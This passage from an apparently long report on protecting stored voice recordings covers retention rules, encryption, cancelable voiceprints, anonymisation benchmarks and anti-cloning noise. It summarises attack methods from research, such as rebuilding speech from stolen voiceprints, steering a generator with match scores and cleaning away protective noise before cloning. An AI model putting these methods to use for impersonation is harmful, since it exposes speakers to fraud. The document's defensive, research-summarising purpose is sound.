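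A company that deletes its call transcripts but keeps the search index may still be keeping many of the sentences. To let staff search calls by meaning, software converts each piece of transcript into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to turn embeddings from one widely used commercial model back into text, and recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones word for word. Their texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and longer passages are probably harder to recover.

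Similar lists exist for sound, for example to detect shouting or hold music. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examines how much they also reveal about who is speaking, using 100 two-second clips from five people. Five speakers are far too few to estimate the risk for a real archive, but the possibility that these files could identify speakers is reason enough to put them on the list.

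Holders of AI training sets should keep a list of which recordings were used to train each model. Deleting a recording later does not undo the training, and without the list nobody can tell which models to retrain or withdraw.

### Ranking them

The danger of a collection of recordings depends on how much clean speech it holds per person, whether the speech is linked to a verified identity, what private content it contains, and whether the same voices are already public.

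Additional speech increases the risk of voice cloning most when a company holds little of it per person. Going from ten seconds per person to a minute provides enough for a fine-tuned clone, while going from one hour to ten mostly adds private content. When a company measures how much speech it holds per person, it should count only that person's own clean speech, and it should include its agents as well as its customers.

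Holders rarely know whether recordings of a person's voice are already public. They can reasonably assume so for executives and broadcasters, but not for anyone else. Even then, public recordings reduce only the value of the audio to an impersonator. A folder that also holds a broadcaster's home address and a complaint about her mortgage still belongs near the top of the priority list.

Asking what a thief who had the whole collection would still lack is more useful than adding up scores for the four factors, which would produce a number with little meaning. A thief with Abceed's English exercises would have lacked the speakers' names, while one with Hello Gym's staff calls, in which employees gave their names and passwords, would have lacked almost nothing. Staff calls like these should come first even if the collection is small and the sound is poor.

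### Deciding what to keep

Privacy law generally requires European companies to delete recordings they no longer need, but other rules require them to keep some. Under MiFID II, the European Union's rules for investment firms, a firm must record phone calls about client orders and keep them for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. This includes calls that were meant to lead to a transaction but didn't. The firm must be able to replay the recordings, so a transcript is not enough.

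The duty is narrower than many retention policies suggest. It covers orders in shares, bonds and similar investments, not calls about lost bank cards. A bank that keeps every call for five years because the duty covers some of them has no legal reason to store most of its archive. A company that expects a lawsuit over a call has a separate duty to keep that recording, even if it is scheduled for deletion.

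By contrast, the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, forbids a business to keep a card's three- or four-digit security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. Keeping an ordinary recording of a customer reading out the code breaks this rule. Some call centres have agents pause the recording at that point, but this fails whenever an agent forgets. It is safer to have the customer type the digits on the keypad while the system masks the tones. The recording can then continue without capturing the code, which also lets a firm meet both requirements when an investment client pays a fee by card. Searching old transcripts for spoken card numbers will show whether the method has been working. Spoken passwords should also be kept out of recordings, although the card companies do not require this.

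A company can replace the audio with a transcript for calls that no rule requires it to keep. A thief can't clone the customer's voice from a transcript, but can still read private content such as a billing complaint. The company also loses evidence. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS2 Technical Report*, ran a current speech recogniser on real, unscripted English recordings, and it got 5.6% of the words wrong. At that rate, a 600-word call contains about 34 errors, and one of them may be in the price or the word "not". A transcript also can't show whether the customer hesitated before agreeing or whether the agent sounded rude, which is much of what quality control listens for. If the caller turns out to have been a fraudster using a voice clone, investigators will want the audio.

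Most of the need for call recordings arises soon after the call, since supervisors review recent calls and many complaints arrive within weeks. A company can check its records to see how often anyone has asked for a recording older than 90 days. If this happens only a few times a year, it can keep audio for 90 days and transcripts for longer, and extend the period for any disputed call.

Suppose a call centre handles $N = 2$ million calls a year and has kept them all for five years. It decides to keep only the share $f = 10\%$ that the law requires for five years, and to delete the others after 90 days. The number of recordings exposed to a thief on any given day falls from $5N$, which is 10 million, to

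$$5fN + (1-f)N\cdot\frac{90}{365} \approx 1{,}000{,}000 + 444{,}000 = 1.44\text{ million},$$

a reduction of 86%. Most of what remains is there because of the legal duty. Cutting the 90 days to 30 would save only another 0.3 million recordings. Finding that the duty really covers 5% of calls would save nearly half a million.

The number of people exposed falls by less. Suppose the calls come from 2 million customers who each phone once a year.

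| | Recordings | Customers with at least one recording |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 million | 2 million |
| After, if the required calls fall on customers at random | 1.44 million | 1.11 million |
| After, if the same customers make the required calls every year | 1.44 million | 0.64 million |

In the random case, more than half of the customers are still exposed, because a 10% chance per call catches 41% of them over five years. One call can easily contain half a minute of the customer's speech. A shorter retention period therefore protects customers whose recordings are all deleted much more than those who still have some in the archive.

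Backups can undo much of the gain from deleting recordings. If the backup system keeps deleted files for another year, the centre actually holds about 3.4 million recordings.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns a file into data that looks random, and only someone with the key, a long secret number, can turn it back. How well this protects the file depends on who can use the key.

Cloud companies usually encrypt their disks and decrypt the data for any request that the storage service accepts. This protects the data if someone steals a disk. It doesn't help if an administrator has left a folder open to the public or a thief has a stolen login, because the service accepts the request in both cases and decrypts the files.

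A holder can instead manage the key separately, so that a reader needs permission for both the file and the key. An administrator who opens the folder by mistake then can't play the recordings. However, some cloud storage services use the customer's key on behalf of anyone allowed to read the file, so file permission alone is again enough. The holder can check for this by trying to play a recording from an account that can read the file but has no permission to use the key.

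The strongest arrangement is for the holder's own software to encrypt each recording with a different key before uploading it, and to keep the keys in a separate service. The storage company then cannot read the recordings. Destroying a recording's key also makes every copy of it unreadable, including copies on old backup tapes. But losing a key by accident has the same effect, which is serious if the law requires the holder to keep the recording.

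None of this stops a thief who controls a machine allowed to request keys, as the malware at Mercor might have. But the thief must then request the keys one at a time from a service that can count the requests.

### Separation, export limits and vendors

People who work with recordings rarely need thousands at once; a supervisor may play forty in a day. If the key service releases at most 100 keys an hour to each account, a thief who uses one account unnoticed for a week could get at most 16,800 recordings, a little over 1% of the 1.44 million in the example. An alarm at 200 a day would cut that much further. Jobs that need the whole archive, such as moving it to a new system, can have a temporary exception that two people approve. Fowler also suggests limiting staff access to set periods and moving records no longer in use out of the main database.

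Identity documents belong in a separate system from recordings, with different logins, under a record number that means nothing on its own. The hospital team in Bengaluru labelled its voice recordings with numbers like this. With this separation, someone who steals a recruiter's interview recordings doesn't also get the candidates' passports. It helps call centres less, because callers tend to start by saying who they are.

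A contract with a vendor should state where the recordings are, when the vendor deletes them, which subcontractors receive them and whether anyone may train models on them. Saygili and colleagues' company, for example, has fairly specific terms. Besides the seven-day limit, it keeps customers' voice data in the European Union and computes speaker embeddings in memory without storing them. Terms like these limit a leak only if the vendor follows them, so the client should sometimes check by asking for a recording that the vendor ought to have deleted.

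Contracts usually also require the vendor to report a break-in quickly, but at Fireworks even immediate notice would have left Uber only about a day to act. Narrow access that expires automatically would have been more reliable. If Fireworks's stored key had opened only the files the vendor needed that day, the intruder would have found far fewer licences.

| Measure | Leaks it would have stopped or reduced | Leaks it would not have stopped | How its failure shows |
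|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and tests for open folders | Hello Gym, Abceed, the photo app | Thefts with stolen credentials | An outsider or an invoice reveals a copy that isn't on the list |
| Shorter retention | Hello Gym, the photo app | Neon, whose recordings were days old | Staff can still play a recording past its deletion date |
| Separately controlled keys | Hello Gym, Abceed | Neon, whose own servers handed out the calls | An account without key permission can play a recording |
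| Checking that each request comes from the recording's owner | Neon | Open folders, which bypass the app | One test customer can fetch another's call |
| Identity documents in a separate system | Mercor, if the gang's claim is true | Hello Gym, whose callers gave their names | One login opens both systems |
| Export limits | Mercor, the Middle Eastern platform | Open folders | A test download of thousands of files sets off no alarm |
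| Narrow, expiring vendor access | Fireworks | Recordings the vendor made itself, as at Hello Gym | Last month's key still works |

### Leaving the recordings on the user's device

A holder can avoid most of these problems by never receiving the recordings. Apple's Personal Voice, a feature for people at risk of losing their speech, builds a synthetic voice on the user's own phone from phrases the user reads aloud, so a break-in at a central voice bank can't expose those recordings.

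The technical obstacles are disappearing. Clark and colleagues compressed ZONOS3-Mini to 0.66 gigabytes without a measurable loss of intelligibility and released a version that runs in a web browser. A speech clinic could give patients such a program and keep no audio of its own, much as the hospital in Bengaluru ran its model offline.

The patient then has to guard the only copy. A person with motor neurone disease who loses a phone may by then be unable to record the phrases again, so an encrypted backup with a relative is close to essential. The worst failure is a backup that turns out not to open when the patient needs it, which a yearly test would catch. A thief who steals the unlocked phone gets the voice, contacts and messages of only one person.

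### What a thief can do with a voiceprint

Voiceprints have long been considered safer to store than recordings, on the theory that nobody can turn the numbers back into a voice. Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024) tested this theory in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*. They assumed that a thief had stolen a set of unencrypted voiceprints, and they used voice conversion, software that changes the voice in an existing recording, to produce speech matching each one. They then ran that speech through a voice check set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors.

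When the thief knew the encoder, the check accepted 99.74% of the fakes. The harder case was an encoder that the thief had never had access to. The thief knew only its general design and had trained another encoder of the same design on different people. The two encoders describe the same voice with different numbers, but the patterns the voices form are similar in shape and mainly turned in a different direction. A single rotation $W$ can therefore translate a stolen voiceprint $\mathbf{y}$ into the thief's own system:

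$$\mathbf{x} \approx W\mathbf{y}.$$

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so similar voices remain similar. The check accepted 6.09% of the fakes without the translation and 90.81% with it.

Thebaud and colleagues estimated the rotation without knowing whose voiceprints they were, by matching the overall pattern of the stolen set with the pattern of their own. They had the voiceprints of roughly 600 people. A thief with one voiceprint would have no pattern to match, which is a good reason to limit exports of voiceprints as well as recordings. The experimental setup also made the attack easier, because both encoders had the same design and were trained on halves of one collection of celebrity interviews. A bank's encoder may differ more, and they left that case to future work.

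These fakes had to convince only a machine. For human listeners, the older evidence is reassuring. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025) cloned 24 voices from Czech radio using only speaker embeddings. Twenty-three listeners rated the likeness from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an even chance that the clone and the original were the same person. Average ratings for the three encoders ranged from 41 to 47. But the system had an older design and was trained on amateur home recordings.

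Newer models do much better. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played listeners a real clip from a meeting and a Qwen3-TTS clone saying the same words, and asked which was real. Listeners would pick a perfect clone half the time. They picked clones made from an embedding alone in 35.6% of rounds, and clones made from the audio and its transcript in 27.0%. With only three listeners, the gap between the two could easily be due to chance, but leaving out the audio did not make the clones obviously less realistic in this test.

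A cloned voice can sound realistic without sounding like the speaker, and studies disagree about whether an embedding alone gives as close a match as the audio. Baroudi and colleagues, using automatic measures, found that the embedding gave a poorer match, both on clean read speech and in meetings. Clark and colleagues found the reverse for ZONOS3-Mini, with an average similarity of 0.812 from the embedding and 0.698 from the audio. The embedding's advantage was largest for recordings made outside the studio. The 0.812 needs some caution, because two real recordings of the same person averaged only 0.738. The higher score probably reflects a cloned voice that lacks the normal variation between recordings.

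Bigger embeddings may also reveal more than the voice. The older ZONOS2 model clones a voice from a list of 2,048 numbers, and Clark and colleagues report that this list also captures background noise, the placement of pauses and the exact words spoken in the reference recording. They had to remove much of this information to train the model properly. The encoder comes from Qwen3-TTS, so at least two open cloning models use the same kind of list. If a company computes its voiceprints with a popular public encoder, thieves may be able to use them in a cloning model without converting them first.

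Face templates have the same weakness. According to *DiffMI* (2025), an attacker can rebuild recognisable faces from face embeddings, which companies often store unencrypted because they consider them harmless. Both kinds of template need the same protection as the recordings and photographs they came from.

### Voiceprints that a bank can cancel

A bank can store each voiceprint in a scrambled form, called a template, and change the scrambling after a theft. *I'm Hearing (Different) Voices* (2022) says that nobody should be able to recover the original voiceprint from the template, that the bank should be able to cancel it, and that nobody should be able to tell that two templates from different companies belong to the same person. According to *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025), the international standard ISO/IEC 24745 adds that recognition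 should work as well as it did without the scrambling.

*ChaRVoC* (2026) describes a simple version for voices. The system turns the voice $v$ into a string of bits $T(v)$, turns a secret key $k$ into another string $H(k)$, and stores

$$f(k,v) = H(k) \oplus T(v),$$

where $\oplus$ compares the strings position by position and writes 1 wherever they differ. Take a four-bit example. If the voice gives 1011 and the key gives 0110, the bank stores 1101. On the next call the customer has a cold and the voice gives 1010, which with the same key becomes 1100. That differs from the stored string in one position, just as the two voice strings do, so the bank can still recognise the customer. After a theft, the customer gets a new key, say 1100, and the bank stores 0111. The stolen 1101 now differs in two of the four positions, no better than a random guess.

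The calculation is also reversible, so a thief who has both the template and the key can recover $T(v)$ exactly. The key must therefore be stored separately from the template, such as on the customer's phone. The protection then depends on the template and the key not leaking together, and a customer who loses the phone has to enrol again. If the bank can verify callers without the callers supplying their keys, it has been storing the keys itself and the scheme has failed.

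A more basic difficulty is that templates have to preserve some of the distances between voices, because matching works only if similar voices produce similar templates. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) describes an attack that uses this leaked information to find inputs a system accepts, without knowing the original biometric. A designer can reduce the leakage only by making the comparison coarser, and a coarser comparison tends to reject more customers.

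The face-recognition paper proposes training several equally good models and switching to another after a theft, so that the stolen templates no longer match. Thebaud and colleagues' results suggest this may protect voices less well, because speech rebuilt from the old voiceprint still imitates the same person, and the new model may accept it. Cancelling a template also doesn't help against a thief who has a recording of the customer.

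### Comparing voiceprints without decrypting them

With ordinary encryption, the bank must decrypt a voiceprint to compare it with a caller, and an intruder on that server can read it at that moment. Fully homomorphic encryption closes this gap by letting a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and decrypting it gives the correct answer.

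Rahulamathavan (2022), in *Privacy-preserving Similarity Calculation of Speaker Features Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, applies it to cosine similarity. The user's device encrypts the voiceprint with the user's own key before enrolment and does the same with each new sample. The server calculates the similarity without seeing either. The top of the cosine fraction needs only multiplication and addition, but the bottom requires dividing by a square root, which the encryption can't do directly. Rahulamathavan gets round this with Newton's method, which finds $1/\sqrt{a}$ by repeating

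$$x_{n+1} = 1.5\,x_n - 0.5\,a\,x_n^3.$$

For $a = 4$ the answer is 0.5. Starting from a guess of 0.4, the formula gives 0.472, then 0.498, then 0.49998.

The encrypted check took less than 1.3 seconds, which a caller would hardly notice. Rahulamathavan reports that the equal error rate rose by 2.8%. If that means percentage points, it is a large increase, since a system that was wrong 2% of the time would be wrong nearly 5% of the time. The bank also needs a way to learn the result without trusting the caller's device to report it.

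For faces, *CipherFace* (2025) found that encryption did not reduce accuracy. It raised the time for one comparison from 0.75 to about 38 milliseconds, but finding and measuring the face already took 1.59 seconds, so the whole check became only about 2% slower. Searching a large database would take much longer. The encrypted calculation alone takes 29 milliseconds, so comparing one face with a million others in turn would take about eight hours. Encrypted comparison therefore suits a bank confirming a claimed identity much better than one looking for a known fraudster among all its callers.

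Somebody still has to compute the voiceprint from the audio. *Towards End-to-End Private Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2022) notes that earlier private systems left this to the user's device. That works for an app but not for an ordinary phone call, where the bank receives the audio. Several servers can compute the voiceprint jointly without any of them having access to the audio, but in *Privacy-preserving Automatic Speaker Diarization* (2022) this took about five minutes and 6.5 gigabytes of traffic for four minutes of speech. That would be impractical for most call centres, at least at 2022 speeds.

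Attackers can fool a voice check even if the stored data stays secret, because many voice-check services report how closely the caller's voice matched the customer's, in addition to accepting or rejecting the call. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, used those scores to steer a speech generator towards a customer's voice, without any recording or voiceprint of that customer. In their best case, 50 attempts were enough to fool the system 91.65% of the time. An older attack that used only the "accepted" or "rejected" result needed at least 10,000 attempts and a sample of the victim's voice. A service should therefore return only the decision and lock the account after a few failures. Moving the check to the customer's phone doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker who controls the phone can read the score from its memory. If the check runs on a server, the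 service can detect such an attack by looking for a run of failed calls to one account, each scoring a little higher than the last, but only if it records the scores internally.

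## Altering recordings so that they reveal or clone less

Deletion, encryption and separate storage protect recordings that stay with their holder. Holders who share recordings, such as a call centre that sends its calls to another company for analysis or a speaker who publishes a talk, can alter the audio first. Voice anonymisation replaces the speaker's voice with a different one and keeps the words. Protective perturbation adds faint noise intended to spoil any clone made from the recording, while leaving the voice recognisable to people.

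Anonymisation is more useful than perturbation against impersonation. An anonymised recording no longer contains a good sample of the person's voice, even if an attacker can sometimes work out who was speaking. Perturbations have failed badly in tests where the attacker cleaned the audio before cloning the voice.

### Separating the words from the speaker

Most anonymisation systems take a recording apart and put it back together with a different speaker. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe dozens of them in their report on the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition that they ran in 2024. B3, one of the sample systems they gave to entrants, works in four steps:

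1. A speech recogniser turns the recording into a sequence of speech sounds. Other software measures the length, pitch and loudness of each sound and computes the speaker embedding.
2. B3 replaces that embedding with an artificial one, whose cosine similarity to the original must be below 0.7.
3. It multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, which blurs the speaker's characteristic melody.
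4. A synthesiser speaks the sounds in the artificial voice, with the altered pitch and loudness but the original lengths.

The last step essentially clones the voice of an invented person. B3 picks a new artificial voice for every recording, because reusing one voice for each customer would let anyone group that customer's calls together.

Two other sample systems, B4 and B5, turn the speech into codes from a fixed list instead of a phonetic transcription. Rounding each moment of speech to the nearest code removes many of the small differences between speakers. The crudest method is to transcribe the recording as ordinary text and have a synthetic voice read it, so that only the words remain.

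### Measuring what is left of the speaker

The competition measures privacy by the equal error rate of an attacker's speaker-recognition software. Suppose the software scores ten pairs of recordings for similarity, five from the same person and five from different people. It labels a pair "same person" when the score is above a threshold. The scores in bold led to wrong labels.

| | Pairs from the same person | Pairs from different people | Threshold | Equal error rate |
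|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, **0.4** | **0.6**, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Anonymised speech | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, **0.3**, **0.2** | **0.6**, **0.5**, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 40% |

A given error rate protects a speaker less when there are fewer suspects. An attacker whose software has an error rate of 30% and who searches a million customers for one caller will wrongly accept about 300,000 of them. If the attacker knows that the speaker was one of ten people at a meeting, the same software will wrongly accept about three of them and will have a 70% chance of accepting the right one.

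The competition assumes that the attacker has a copy of the anonymisation software and several recordings of each suspect, labelled with their real name. The attacker puts these recordings through the software too, so that anonymised speech is compared with anonymised speech. The attacker also anonymises 364 hours of speech by 921 other people and uses it to train a recogniser to detect any traces of a speaker that the software leaves behind. It is sensible to assume the attacker has the software, because researchers publish many of these systems and a company can't count on keeping its choice secret.

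### Results that proved too optimistic

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in 2024. The test recordings were audiobook readings, and the attacker's equal error rate was 4.6% without anonymisation. Only six systems raised it to 40% or more, and two of those broke the competition's rules. The table compares three systems that followed the rules. Its last column gives the share of sentences for which software picked the correct emotion from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

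| Treatment | Equal error rate | Words a recogniser got wrong | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Conversion to a blend of other voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Random mixture of conversion and re-speaking | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcribing and re-speaking | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

Re-speaking from text hid the speaker almost perfectly but lost nearly all the emotion. The mixed system is a weaker compromise than its average suggests. It picks one of two methods for each sentence, and 40% of the time it picks a kind of voice conversion that typically had an equal error rate of 10% or less when used alone. In a call with ten sentences from the customer, about four would be weakly protected.

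The organisers then invited other researchers to attack seven of the systems. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attacks cut the equal error rate by 7 to 18 percentage points, or by 25% to 44% of its previous value. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, and described the remaining protection as moderate, with rates above 25% for the best methods. In their later report, Tomashenko and colleagues put the rates for the leading entrants above 20% in one passage and below 20% in another.

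The early error rates were too high because every team had tested its system against the same standard recogniser with fixed settings. A high error rate could mean that the anonymiser had removed traces of the speaker, or only that this recogniser failed to detect them. For six of the seven systems, one team made the best attack by taking a recogniser already trained on other speech and adapting it to the anonymised recordings.

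The organisers of the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge made the standard attacker much stronger. It is first trained on about 9,000 hours of speech that other software has converted from one voice to another, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues. Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new attackers against the same two sample systems, B4 and B5, in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*. With the new attacker, the equal error rate fell from 30% to 14% for B4 and from 34% to 21% for B5.

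Part of this fall may come from the choice of test pairs, since the 2026 rules add pairs of a man and a woman. *LiveAnon* (2026), a paper on anonymising speech as it is spoken, treats the two competitions' rates as not directly comparable. Even so, a company that adopted B4 in 2024 because of its published score would have had much less protection by 2026 with the same software.

### What an average hides

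*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk to each person separately. The researchers used the anonymisers B3 or B5 to alter clips from 4,949 speakers in the Common Voice collection. An attack succeeded if the attacker's software ranked the right person first among up to 22,024 named candidates. The team ran 55 searches per speaker in each of 18 set-ups, covering every combination of the two anonymisers, three recognisers, and one, three or five clips of speech.

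In any one set-up, the software almost never found a large group of speakers and almost always found another large group. With a single clip, most speakers were close to safe, but with five, the software found most of them in all 55 searches. The clips average about five seconds, so five hold some 25 seconds of speech, less than many customers say in one call.

A company would struggle to pick out the most exposed people and give their recordings extra protection, because only five speakers were in the most exposed quarter in all 18 set-ups, while 87% were in it at least once. The groups did overlap more than chance would predict. When only the anonymiser changed, the speakers common to both groups made up 29% of the two groups combined, compared with about 14% for two random quarters of the speakers. Some people therefore seem easier to find than others, but a company can't tell from one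 test whom the next attacker will find.

Anonymised recordings can still reveal a speaker's accent. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could identify 13 English accents, with ten speakers for each. The software was right for 57% of the original clips, 28% of those anonymised with B4, and 8% of those anonymised with B5, which is no better than guessing. B4 hid some accents better than others. Recognition fell from 78% to 62% for clips from England, and from 88% to 21% for South Asian clips.

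Scores for North American accents are harder to interpret because B3 tends to make everyone sound American or Canadian. The software correctly identified the accent in 67% of Canadian clips, partly because it would have given the same answer for any speaker.

The same study shows why it is hard to preserve emotion while hiding the speaker's identity. One of the 2024 entrants preserved emotion unusually well. When Bakari and colleagues attacked it with a recogniser that concentrates on rhythm, accent and manner of speaking, the equal error rate was 22% to 24%, compared with 36% for one that relies mainly on timbre. People express emotion through pitch and timing, which also differ from person to person, so a system that preserves emotion tends to preserve some of the speaker's identity too.

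An attacker can also narrow down who a speaker might be by guessing facts about them. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) described 72 celebrities by gender, age group, accent and profession, and 39% of them had a combination that nobody else shared. This is unsurprising with only 72 people and more than a thousand possible combinations. Few of a call centre's two million customers would have a unique combination, but the danger is greater in small groups, such as the staff of one office. Software also guessed these facts poorly from anonymised speech, getting even gender right only 47% to 80% of the time.

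### What re-identification gives an impersonator

All these attacks require recordings of the suspect's real voice, labelled with the suspect's name. Anyone who has those can already clone the voice. An attacker who matches an anonymised call to a customer learns about the customer's affairs, which a transcript with the customer's name on it would also have revealed.

A thief who has only the anonymised call can clone only the artificial voice. None of these experiments tried to rebuild the original voice from what remained, so they don't rule this out. But a trace of rhythm or accent that is enough to pick the speaker from a list is probably far too little for a convincing clone. However, some recent systems are deliberately reversible so that investigators can recover the original voice, and the means of reversing them needs the same protection as the original recordings.

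In October 2026, Panariello and colleagues proposed altering the named recordings that the attacker relies on. Before posting a video, the speaker adds faint noise to its sound. People hear little difference, but if an attacker runs the sound through the anonymisation software, the result is largely unintelligible and the comparison fails. The anonymised recordings need no added noise, so the method can even help with ones that a company has already released.

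Against the 2026 attacker, moderate noise raised the equal error rate from 14% to 45% for B4 and from 21% to 47% for B5. The noise designed for B4 degraded the posted recordings somewhat, and a speech recogniser got 7% of their words wrong, up from 1.9%. Panariello and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to remove the noise. Most cleaning methods left B4's equal error rate at 20% to 22%, still above the original 14%, but one removed almost all of the protection.

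The method also depends on the speaker having treated every recording an attacker might find, since one old interview without the noise could be enough to defeat it. The noise is specific to one anonymiser. The method seems most useful to organisations that control nearly all the named recordings of their speakers, which few call centres do.

### Which uses of call-centre audio survive

Altering the recordings affects analysis of the words least. A vendor can still count complaints, search for topics and check whether agents read out the required warnings. In tests on clean audiobooks, a speech recogniser got 4% to 6% of words wrong after the three sample systems had altered the speech, compared with 1.8% for the original. But a company that only needs the words analysed can transcribe the calls itself and send the text, and re-speaking that text in a synthetic voice adds almost nothing that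 a vendor could use.

Anonymised audio is therefore mainly worth sending when the vendor needs to know how people spoke. Tomashenko and colleagues cite outside analysis of call-centre speech as a case where anonymisers should preserve emotion. After processing by the best rule-abiding system in their strictest privacy category, software recognised emotion 47% of the time, down from 71% on the original speech. Sadness was the hardest emotion to preserve, and several systems made it almost unrecognisable. A company searching for distressed callers would miss many of them, and the loss in practice could be larger, because the test used the voices of only ten actors.

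Developers can train speech recognisers on anonymised calls, but a system such as B5 removes most of the accent variety that makes real calls valuable for training. Results in other languages can be much worse. Miao and colleagues tested a multilingual system that re-speaks recordings from a transcription. It reached an average equal error rate of 41%, but a recogniser got 22% of the words in the output wrong, and 31% in German. Emotion recognition was no better than guessing.

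In English, that system's equal error rate was only 23%, although it should have passed on only the words. The attacker may have been matching the words, since readers of different audiobooks use different vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues mention earlier work in which some speakers could be identified by their words alone.

Even a voice anonymiser that works perfectly leaves the caller's words unchanged, including statements such as "this is Anna Kowalski, I'm calling about my father's account". Software can remove names, but the surrounding sentences may still identify the caller, and a station announcement in the background can reveal where the caller was.

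If the company must keep the original calls as evidence or for a regulator, anonymisation protects only the copies it sends out. It is also unclear how well anonymisation works on speech recorded over phone lines or in noisy rooms, because the competition has tested only clean recordings of one person at a time. In one earlier study that Tomashenko and colleagues cite, anonymising noisy, spontaneous speech distorted the words.

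Before sending real calls to a vendor, a company could test its system on several minutes of speech from 50 employee volunteers. The company should use telephone audio and the strongest available attacker, and count how many employees the attacker identifies. An average error rate could look acceptable even if the attacker identified the same ten employees every time.

### Noise that spoils a clone

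Anonymisation is no use to people who want their audience to recognise them. For them, researchers developed protective perturbations. If $x$ is the original recording, the speaker publishes

$$x' = x + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is noise too faint to bother a listener. Software shapes the noise so that a cloning model misreads the voice, for example by computing a speaker embedding far from the real one. The clone then sounds like somebody else.

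*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2021, when Huang and colleagues published the method now known as AttackVC. VoiceGuard followed in 2023 and used a model of human hearing to keep the noise inaudible. AntiFake, from the same year, used noise designed to work against several cloning models at once, in the hope that it would also work against untested models.

The developers of these methods reported good results, but mostly against impersonators who cloned the protected recording without altering it. Fan and colleagues tested what happens when the impersonator cleans the recording first. They tested the three protections with 25 speakers and six cloning methods, but used only five of the cloning methods against AttackVC and VoiceGuard. They ran two automatic speaker checks on the clones. Every clone had passed at least one of the checks when the team made it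 from unprotected audio.

| Protection | Clones accepted without cleaning | After the best earlier cleaning method | After the team's own cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

Each range gives the averages for the two checks. Existing cleaning software, made for other purposes, defeated AttackVC and VoiceGuard most of the time. AntiFake was harder to defeat until the team applied a method designed to restore the vocal details that cloning needs. AntiFake was also less effective against the two cloning models it had not been designed for. Even without cleaning, the checks accepted 33% to 46% of those models' clones.

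In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from cleaned recordings also sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones. Fan and colleagues then tested a defender who had every advantage, including full knowledge of the cleaning software when designing the noise. For one combination of protection and cloning model, one of the checks still accepted more than 80% of the clones.

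*TTS-Guard* (2026), a later paper by another group about proving who owns a speech model, similarly reports that the same cleaning method cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

### Newer defences that claim to survive cleaning

*Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) reports that its noise still caused more than 90% of clones to fail after each of four clean-up operations, such as filtering the sound or lowering its sampling rate. This is a weak test, because AntiFake also withstands such operations. When Fan and colleagues cleaned AntiFake's recordings with a method built from simple operations, the checks accepted only 11% to 16% of the clones, no more than without cleaning. The stronger method then defeated the protection on the same recordings. The clearer advance in *Silence-the-Mimic* is speed, since it protects a recording in one or two seconds, while AntiFake takes around 40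 at its most thorough setting.

*MUTE* (2026), from November, reports a somewhat harder test, in which its noise remained effective after treatment with WavePurifier, one of the more sophisticated cleaning programs. But in Fan and colleagues' comparison, WavePurifier raised the acceptance rate of clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings only to about 30%, less than half of what their own method achieved. *MUTE* also addresses a different threat, software that uses a voice recording to animate a talking face, so its results provide little evidence about whether someone could clone the voice.

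Neither result shows that a perturbation can withstand the kind of cleaning that defeated AntiFake. Some researchers now include cleaning in their standard tests. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers newer protections such as SafeSpeech and Enkidu, includes an attacker who runs a noise remover before cloning. Anyone considering a commercial product of this kind should ask how it performed against the strongest published cleaning method and against cloning models released after the product.

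### A published recording cannot be updated

A speaker chooses the noise once, on the day of publication, and can't change it in copies that other people have downloaded. Impersonators can keep a copy and try every cleaning program and cloning model that appears afterwards. AntiFake's protection lasted about two years. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new tool will defeat a particular kind of noise, the chance that the noise still works is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, after five years and 11% after ten.

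Better noise may not prevent cloning, because the altered recording must still sound like the speaker. The features people use to recognise the voice remain in the file, so a cleaning program always has something to recover. A cloning model that processed speech more as people hear it might be unaffected by the noise.

The fall in B4's score shows that anonymisation also weakens as attackers improve, and a research group can't recall an anonymised collection once it has published it. But better tools can recover only what the anonymiser left in the recording, so the timbre that B3 discarded is gone if the holder has deleted the original. A company that shares calls with a single vendor can also require the vendor to delete old copies when a better attack appears.

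If a perturbation did last, it would also interfere with clones that people want. If someone had added effective protective noise to Ian Barry's old interview, the cloning service might have given him a stranger's voice.

### When each technique is worth its cost

| Situation | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor analyses what callers talk about | Send transcripts without names | The vendor gets the words and no voice to clone |
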